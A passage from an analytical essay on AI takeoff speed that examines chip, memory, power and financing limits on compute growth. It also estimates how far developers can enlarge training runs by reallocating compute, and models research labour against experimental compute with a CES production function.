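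Training also causes delay, because a new algorithm may not improve the AI researchers until the developer trains a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

If each run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, all future runs together take

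length of the first run / (1 − *k*)

If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models better, so *r* has to stay above one after those gains are subtracted. Davidson estimated that the need for retraining would make the time from the first fully automated AI research to superhuman AI up to three times longer. Developers could avoid some of the delay with improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, but nobody knows how much progress those would allow.

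## How fast chips and power can expand, and whether AI can speed this up

The calculations so far assume that the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. That rate is recent and depends on factories, power stations and lenders. AI may be able to raise it.

### Current growth

The 2.5-fold annual rate is the growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which doubles every nine months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. It presented that figure as growth in total capacity, but according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, its researchers fitted that trend to quarterly sales too.

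The two estimates differ mainly because the earlier one includes 2023. Additions grew about sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

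When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the total stock of AI compute slows only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million, and the stock will still grow 2.7-fold, to 53 million.

Growth in a single quarter can differ greatly from the trend. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google with its TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful ones.

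H100-equivalents also understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which matters for takeoff. They measure calculations, but agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, also depend on how fast chips can read from memory and pass data to one another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports growth of 4.6-fold in a year in the capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6-fold for calculations. If agents come to do most AI research, the number of artificial researchers that the world's chips can run may grow more than 2.5-fold a year, even without better software.

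### The largest data centers

Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the largest site was Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI had just built, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power capacity at the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

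The two doubling times together show how much more computing each watt provides:

yearly growth in computing = 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

yearly growth in power = 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3

yearly growth in computing per watt ≈ 3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware in general improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a site with a fixed power supply could hold more than five times as much computing capacity after five years if its owner replaced all the chips.

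The seven-month doubling time is an average, and growth is uneven. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites, nothing overtakes Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google data center reaches 2 million H100-equivalents. Two more records follow within three months, the second when Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana reaches 3.7 million in January 2028. Between July 2026 and January 2028, the record would double about every ten months instead of every seven. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may still add sites or speed up existing ones. But it does show that capacity at the largest site can stay flat for over a year and then more than triple in a few months.

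### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer on which a chip factory, or fab, prints the logic circuits that do the calculations. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the finished logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the circuits running. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory.

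An AI chip needs advanced logic wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of any one of them limits output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. These companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but more packaging and memory would require new manufacturing capacity.

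Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, about a 1.9-fold increase. If chips also performed about 1.35 times better for their size, in line with the long-run trend, total computing power would grow about 2.6-fold (1.9 × 1.35). That is close to the observed growth, but the comparison is rough because newer chips may take up more packaging space.

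Memory became the main limit during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

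High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked layers of ordinary memory, so a shortage of one spreads to the other. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026. AI companies are thus expanding partly by taking memory from other products. This is faster than building new factories, but it can continue only until there is little memory left to take.

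The supply of logic wafers has tightened as well. In June 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped the company's supply and that it was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, Nvidia and other chip companies were short of both wafers and packaging, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). One cause is that new AI chips such as Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is also used for many phone chips.

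TSMC is converting some of its older 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. New 3-nanometer plants should start up in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in the United States in the second half and in Japan in 2028, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Asked when supply would catch up, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said it "takes two to three years to build a new fab", t.media reported.

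Shortages of ordinary parts can also limit chip production. Broadcom has said that optical components and printed circuit boards limit its output, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* on December 4, 2026. A company with enough wafers and memory may therefore still be unable to finish its chips.

For the industry as a whole, memory is probably the tightest input in late 2026. AI companies already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, but only a minority of advanced wafers, and they can bid for more wafers. Another input could become the tightest when Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

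### Power and permits

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A power shortage affects AI differently from a memory shortage, because companies can connect to the grid, build their own gas plants, or move to a place with spare supply. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and power capacity at the largest sites has kept growing since then.

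Suitable sites are nonetheless scarce, because they must already have a large grid connection, permits and the necessary electrical equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this by using five sites from several developers, so that a delay with one connection or permit would not hold up the other sites.

Local opposition may make this harder. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states on November 3, 2026. One town's refusal doesn't reduce the number of chips, and the developer can try elsewhere. But if many places refuse at once, chips may sit unused in warehouses, and the stock in operation would then grow more slowly than sales suggest.

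### Chips or money

Some people in the industry think money has become the tighter limit. The Information made this case after a panel with executives from three companies that rent out AI chips and have an interest in attracting capital. Nvidia's chief executive says one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

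Anthropic's expansion is the best-documented evidence on the other side. When it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders still provided nearly $50 billion, with $34.5 billion for TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

Suppliers made most of these loans safer. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centers. The largest block of debt with Broadcom's support paid 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it paid 8.5%. Part of that gap exists because the lenders without support are also repaid last.

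Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but AI shares fell sharply soon afterwards. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The fall could weaken financing like Anthropic's, because a supplier's promise to cover losses is worth less to lenders when the supplier's prospects also depend on the AI boom.

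Prices and order books can help show which limit applies. If money were the limit, fabs would have spare capacity and chip rents would fall. Instead, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. On November 23, after most of the fall in share prices, TSMC's advanced capacity was still short of demand, and Cliff Hou, a senior executive, said short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but the shortage itself suggests chips were still the limit.

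We can infer little about 2028 from these signs, because orders that companies cancel now would mostly have become working chips a year or more later. If a financing crisis stopped spending from growing after the end of 2026, but chips kept getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, sales in 2027 would be 43 million H100-equivalents instead of 83 million. The total stock of chips would still grow, but 1.8-fold instead of 2.6-fold.

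### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because each increase in scale takes longer to arrange than the last. It compared the amounts a developer might invest with the lead time at each level of investment, meaning the time between deciding to add capacity and using it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
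| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this basis, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. The argument also depends on investors funding expansion in steps. Few would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, wait for the resulting product, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times mean longer gaps between decisions.

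At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. If it took one year longer, growth would fall to about 1.9-fold a year, and if the next one took two years longer than the original two and a half, growth would fall to 1.7-fold. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI would have reached a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 on its earlier trend, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

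The slowdown has not appeared so far. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. This is partly because Anthropic's lenders did not wait for the returns from one expansion before funding the next. They arranged much of the money in early 2026, before the company's revenue took off.

Construction has also gone faster than the table suggests. xAI installed the 100,000 chips of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a data center of that size usually takes one to two years. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to 560,000 H100-equivalents by April 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to take until late 2029 or 2030, but in its June 2026 data it expects the site to be running millions of H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

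Colossus shows that a data center can be built quickly, but not that chip supply can grow quickly. xAI could move so fast because Nvidia had already made the chips or was about to. The 100,000 chips in Colossus 1 provided about 2% of the AI computing power that the industry produced in 2024. One company can expand faster by getting chips and power before its rivals, but the industry as a whole is limited by how many chips are made.

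Once every chip is in use, the steps in Epoch AI's table that matter most are upgrading fabs and building new ones. The machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive from ASML, the Dutch company that supplies most of the key equipment. A project may also need a review under American environmental law, and these reviews took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018.

Chip companies are investing to relieve this limit. On its July investor call, TSMC said it planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, and significantly more over the next three years than over the last three (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Morningstar notes that ASML plans to raise the number of machines it can make each year by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028. These machines add to those already in fabs.

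### A forecast from 2025

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff, came with a detailed forecast of chip supply, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean predicted in April 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Total chip area would grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit area 1.35-fold, which multiply to about 2.2-fold. Parts of the forecast can now be compared with later estimates.

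| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Power for AI data centers at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion a year |

Computing power has so far grown slightly faster than Dean predicted in a forecast written for a fast takeoff. Dean predicted 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and growth at the recent rate would bring the total to about 53 million. Power and spending were much further above the forecast, although the two sources may not count exactly the same equipment.

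Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production until the end of 2027, and thought it very unlikely that wafers would. But TSMC was already short of advanced wafers in mid-2026. After 2027, he expected wafers to limit growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gains in performance, total computing power produced would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the developer in the earlier example that wanted 100 times more compute would wait nearly nine years for hardware alone, compared with five years at 2.5-fold growth.

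### How AI could loosen the limit

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving software, chip technology, or chip production. They expect an acceleration that includes hardware to start more gradually than one in software alone, but think it could eventually become very fast.

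Better chip designs are the quickest hardware route to more compute, because a fab can switch to a new design without a new building. Engineers still have to check the design, make test chips, fix any faults, and prepare for mass production. AI could shorten the design and checking, but the physical manufacturing still takes time. Fabs make the logic for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and installation takes from a few weeks to three months. Chips based on a finished design would therefore start doing useful work after roughly six months.

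A new chip design also improves only new chips, while a software improvement could benefit existing ones too. Suppose the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and AI produces a design that doubles the computing power of each new chip. If the first of these chips start work after six months, the stock after one year is 3.4 times its original size instead of 2.5 times, a gain of 37%. After two years, the gain is 75%.

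The gain would also be smaller if memory remained the limit. In that case, a design that doubles the speed of the logic but needs twice as much memory would not increase total computing power. AI would have to find designs that use less memory for the same work, or help memory makers produce more in their existing factories. Fabs could also make fewer faulty chips, but the gain from this is limited. If 80% of a fab's chips worked, eliminating every fault would raise its output of working chips by a quarter.

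Dean expected AI to improve chips only slightly by 2027. He thought chips made that year would have 2.4 times the performance of an H100 for the same area with AI's help, instead of 2.2 times. He reasoned that further gains in chip efficiency were getting harder, and that AI companies would assign most of their artificial researchers to other work. Companies would have good reason to do this if software research offered faster returns, as the case for a software explosion implies.

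Faster construction would help data centers and fabs in different ways. Robots and better planning could help build data centers sooner, so that chips already made would start running earlier. This would be a one-time gain. If the delay between sale and operation fell from six months to zero, the stock of chips in operation would jump by about 60% at present growth rates, then grow no faster than sales.

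Faster fab construction would increase the flow of chips, but it takes longer to have any effect. Even if robots could build a fab overnight, the owner would wait a year or more for ASML's machines unless AI had sped up their production too. Any of ASML's suppliers could cause a similar delay. AI could draft a permit application in minutes, but people would still decide whether to grant the permit. Epoch AI considers large savings from automation possible but very speculative.

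Revenue from AI already speeds up investment, even when no AI system designs chips or builds fabs. As models improve, customers pay more for them, and developers use the money to rent or buy more chips. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

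Spending on AI compute takes effect at different speeds. A developer can rent another company's chips almost at once, though this only moves existing chips from one user to another. Anthropic's TPU systems arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The same spending encourages TSMC and the memory companies to build fabs, which start producing two or three years later.

Revenue can't keep speeding up growth indefinitely while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace. Epoch AI calculates that once leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, total AI investment would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute annually. Investment that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of today's world output. The economy could support this for long only if AI were already making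 it much larger.

| What AI improves | Earliest effect on working compute | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | About six months after a design is finished | Only new chips benefit |
| Output of existing fabs | Months | The share of output that fabs now lose |
| Data center construction | Months | The number of chips already made |
| Fab construction | Two years or more | Machines, permits and suppliers |
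| Revenue for investment | About a year for new data centers, two to three for new fabs | The size of the economy |

None of these routes is likely to multiply the world's computing power within weeks, but over several years they could reinforce one another and add to gains in software. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study this kind of interaction with a growth model in which research in one field can make research in another more productive.

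Software and hardware gains together can accelerate progress even when neither would do so alone. Suppose that *r*, the returns to software research, is 0.7, too low for a software intelligence explosion, but that each doubling of cumulative research also brings 0.5 doublings of computing power per chip. If both gains let the world run more AI researchers, research capacity doubles 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research, and progress accelerates. But the hardware gains reach researchers only as new chips replace or outnumber old ones. Without the hardware gains, the total falls below one, the threshold for acceleration, so this kind of acceleration could go no faster than the world can make and install chips.

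## Whether the largest training runs can grow faster than the chip supply

The case for a smooth takeoff assumes that if the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest training runs do too. Until recently, they grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest language model runs grew four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models since early 2025.

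A developer can outpace the supply by taking chips from other companies, from its own experiments or from its customers. It can also train for longer, link several sites, or use less precise arithmetic. Each of these has a ceiling, so one can express its value as the supply growth it replaces. A gain of *k*-fold is worth

ln(*k*) / ln(2.5) years

A doubling is therefore worth about nine months of supply growth, and a tenfold gain about two and a half years.

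### Taking chips from other companies

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last two columns compare these figures with the earlier estimates of 16 million and 12 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
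| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

If OpenAI took over every AI chip in the world, its compute would grow seven- to ninefold. The combined compute of the five developers could grow only 2- to 2.6-fold, because much of the compute that one of them could take already belongs to the others.

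One developer can enlarge its training runs within months by renting chips from another, which then can't use them itself. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 then held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

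Google and Meta can move chips from their other businesses to their AI labs without buying or renting more. Google was operating about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so DeepMind could have increased its compute about 2.5-fold by taking them all. But about half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran services such as recommender systems. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on Instagram, and it makes its money from advertising.

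Developers have increased their share of the world's chips only gradually. OpenAI's larger share contributed a factor of only about 1.33 to its growth in 2025. In an Epoch AI scenario, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, or in about three if the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year. Either way, the extra growth is spread over years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was still growing faster than the world's computing capacity in November 2026.

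### Taking chips from experiments

A developer has more room to grow its final training runs by shifting compute from its other research. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so moving the whole budget to them would have allowed about ten times as much training. The same calculation with Denain and Wu's figures gives increases of about 8 times for Z.ai and 4.4 times for MiniMax.

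The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated final-run compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would be about 12% of the budget, and the possible gain would also be about eightfold.

These shares measure spending rather than calculations performed. Spending is the right basis here because a chip moved to a final run would be used about as heavily as the others in that run.

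The early gains are cheap in lost experiments, and the last ones are very expensive.

| Share of research compute in final runs | Gain in final-run compute | Cut in experiments and other research | Worth in supply growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 2-fold | 11% | 9 months |
| 50% | 5-fold | 44% | 1.8 years |
| 100% | 10-fold | 100% | 2.5 years |

A developer could thus double its final runs by giving up about a ninth of its other research. A tenfold increase would have taken about $4.5 billion from OpenAI's other research in 2024. Developers use that research to learn which methods work at scale, so a company that stopped it would risk its largest run ever on less-tested methods and have few new ideas for the next model.

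The length of a run also limits its size, because the tenfold figure compares a full year of research compute with a full year of final runs. A three-month run on all of a developer's research chips would use a quarter of the year's research compute, which is only 2.5 times what final runs normally use in a year. For a nine-month run, the multiple would be 7.5. The gain over the largest previous run could be greater, since a year's final runs may cover several models. If the largest of them used half of that compute, the multiples would double to 5 and 15.

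Companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. Denain and Wu think MiniMax's higher share fits this pattern, and they cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai's share does not fit, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute, less than a third of what OpenAI spent on final runs alone. A follower of that size could train a model with far more compute than it had used before and still not exceed the largest run to date.

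### Taking chips from customers

If final training runs used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, as estimated earlier, OpenAI could have made them about 20 times larger by moving all its compute to them. Using the chips that serve customers would therefore at most double the gain OpenAI could get by ending its experiments alone.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute, and that inference brought in $4.5 billion of revenue. If Anthropic had moved all its inference compute to research, its research compute would have grown about 1.7-fold, equal to seven months of growth in the chip supply. But it would have lost all its revenue, or about $1.67 for every dollar of compute moved. Lenders and investors would also have had less reason to fund its next data centers.

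A developer can free some chips by serving customers more efficiently, without turning any away. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that improvements to low-level code, many of them written by GPT‑5.6 Sol, cut the cost of serving models by 20%. If half the company's chips serve customers and the other half do research, this frees a tenth of all its chips, enough to increase research compute by a fifth. But OpenAI also says demand is growing faster than capacity, so customers may well use most of the freed chips.

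### How quickly companies move compute

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can change how it uses its chips very quickly. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of that model family, reports that the share of research compute used to run AI models that write and test code for the company's own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, which is equivalent to doubling every 27 days.

OpenAI did not give the share itself. It must have started at 1% or less, because it could not end above 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect other research, but a rise from 0.3% to 30% would be a major change in how the company works. The company's use of AI agents, measured in the tokens (pieces of text) they process, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. This may be because larger models used more compute for each token, or because the two figures cover different groups of staff.

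The growth continued after July. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values researchers' use of these agents at the prices outside customers pay. If agents used 1% of research compute and their share doubled every month, they would use all of it in less than seven months. So the share must soon grow more slowly, even if spending on agents keeps growing at the same rate.

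This shift moves compute towards AI systems that help with research, without making final runs larger. That suggests OpenAI currently sees more value in extra research labour than in a bigger run. If the company changed its mind, it could easily reassign the chips from the agents to a larger run.

An episode in August 2026 gives a better idea of how fast a company can move chips between models. OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week, Astra-class models had 59% fewer chips for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Other models had 17% more, which offset about 85% of the fall.

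These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of that compute fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Researchers evidently had other jobs ready to run. A record-sized final run would take longer to prepare, because the developer has to assemble the training data and check that its methods work at the new scale, but the chips would not cause much delay.

### Longer runs

Developers can also make a training run larger by extending it. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

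This growth has a limit because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts too early, it commits to old technology, and if it starts too late, it has little time to train. When hardware and software together improve by a factor of *G* each year, the best length for the run is

1 / ln(*G*) years

Epoch AI assumes that software improves threefold a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This makes *G* about 4 and the best length for a training run 8.6 months. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. After December 2026, the longest runs could therefore become only about 15% longer on the central estimate, or 2.5 times as long at the late end of the range.

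Faster software progress would shorten the best length for a training run. If software doubled in efficiency every month, as in the earlier example of an explosion, a run should last only about six weeks, so developers would put less compute into each one. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year, they could usefully train for about 17 months.

Longer training is also a poor way to produce a sudden jump, because the larger model is finished later. A developer expecting new chips can add them to a run in progress, although Epoch AI notes that this takes engineering work.

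### Linked sites and lower precision

A very large run may need more chips than any one site holds. At the end of 2025, about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents were at Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana. Anthropic could have trained on 2.4 times as much compute by linking all its sites as it could at Rainier alone. Without linking, a developer might be unable to use all its chips in a single run, though linking doesn't increase the number of chips it has.

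A larger run may also waste more of its chips' capacity. Chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly, and the delays tend to grow with the number of chips. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, argues that most engineering work on large runs only makes up for these delays. It finds that the share of the chips' theoretical speed that large runs achieve has varied less than twofold in six years. Denain and Wu assume a share of 15–35% for the main stage of training at the Chinese companies. The share could rise in principle, but developers have had strong reasons to raise it for years.

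Lower precision has a more definite benefit. A chip can do more calculations per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. For the Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use theoretical speeds of 1,513 trillion calculations per second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16. Switching would therefore allow a run about 1.5 times larger on the same chips. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training, but each developer can gain from the switch only once.

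### The size of the jump and who would notice

Suppose a developer put all its research chips into one nine-month run, rented 25% more, and switched to 8-bit arithmetic. The run would use the equivalent of 7.5 × 1.25 × 1.5 ≈ 14 times the compute that normally goes to a year's final runs. That is nearly three years of supply growth in nine months, which is sudden by the definition used here. A more cautious developer might use half its research chips for six months and change nothing else. Its run would use 2.5 times the normal compute, an increase equal to one year of supply growth, and it could continue many of its experiments.

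In the earlier example, a developer with no slack had to wait five years for new chips before it could fully use a method that made good use of 100 times more compute. If it could get a 14-fold increase in compute from its own resources, it would need only another sevenfold increase from new chips, which would take about two years. A developer can therefore scale up as though it had considerable slack, even when every chip in the world is in use.

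A developer could grow its largest training run faster than its chip supply by pausing its experiments and using their chips for the run, but it could do this only once. The next run could grow no faster than the developer's chip supply, and it would have to be smaller if the developer wanted to resume its experiments.

Outsiders would notice some of these changes more easily than others.

| Source of extra compute | Largest one-off gain | Worth in supply growth | What outsiders could see |
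|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies, for the five leaders together | 2- to 2.6-fold | 9–12 months | Rental deals and higher chip prices |
| The developer's own experiments | 10-fold over a full year | 2.5 years | Very little |
| The developer's customers, if they use half its chips | 2-fold | 9 months | Usage limits, higher prices and lost revenue |
| Longer runs, from December 2026 | 1.15- to 2.5-fold | 2–12 months | A longer wait for the next model |
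| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5-fold | 6 months | Nothing |

Moving chips from experiments to a training run would enlarge the run the most and would be the hardest change to detect. The chips would stay in the same buildings, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from satellite pictures, sales figures or power contracts. Outsiders' knowledge of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 comes from press reports, and MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending only when they went public. To learn about such a run before the model's release, outsiders would need the developer to tell them how it was using its chips.

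## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce experimental compute

A developer that moves its experimental chips to a final training run loses the experiments those chips would have run. How much this matters depends on whether more or better researchers could make up for the loss. The answer also affects how likely a software intelligence explosion is.

### Researchers waiting for results

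Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model or its training data will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. A million AI researchers could write the code very quickly, but their experiments would have to share the same chips. Each further improvement would also take more experiments than the last. Sceptics of a software explosion conclude that most of the extra researchers would be waiting for results.

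Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply research labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

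### How labour and compute combine

Economists use production functions to describe how much output a set of inputs yields. Both sides of this dispute use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour, and *F* is the research effort they produce together. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three equal one today. The weight γ measures how much compute matters at present. If γ is 0.5, 1% more compute gives about 0.5% more research effort. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of

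σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and research effort cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ). If σ equals one, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). Effort has no ceiling, but with equal weights, raising it tenfold takes 100 times as much labour. If σ is above one, the labour term eventually outweighs the compute term, and effort grows in proportion to labour.

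The table shows research effort with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Research labour | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

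By this formula, the interviewed researchers' guesses of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93. These are all below one, so each implies a ceiling on the speed-up, but the ceilings range from 2-fold to many thousandfold.

### What a 32-fold ceiling would allow

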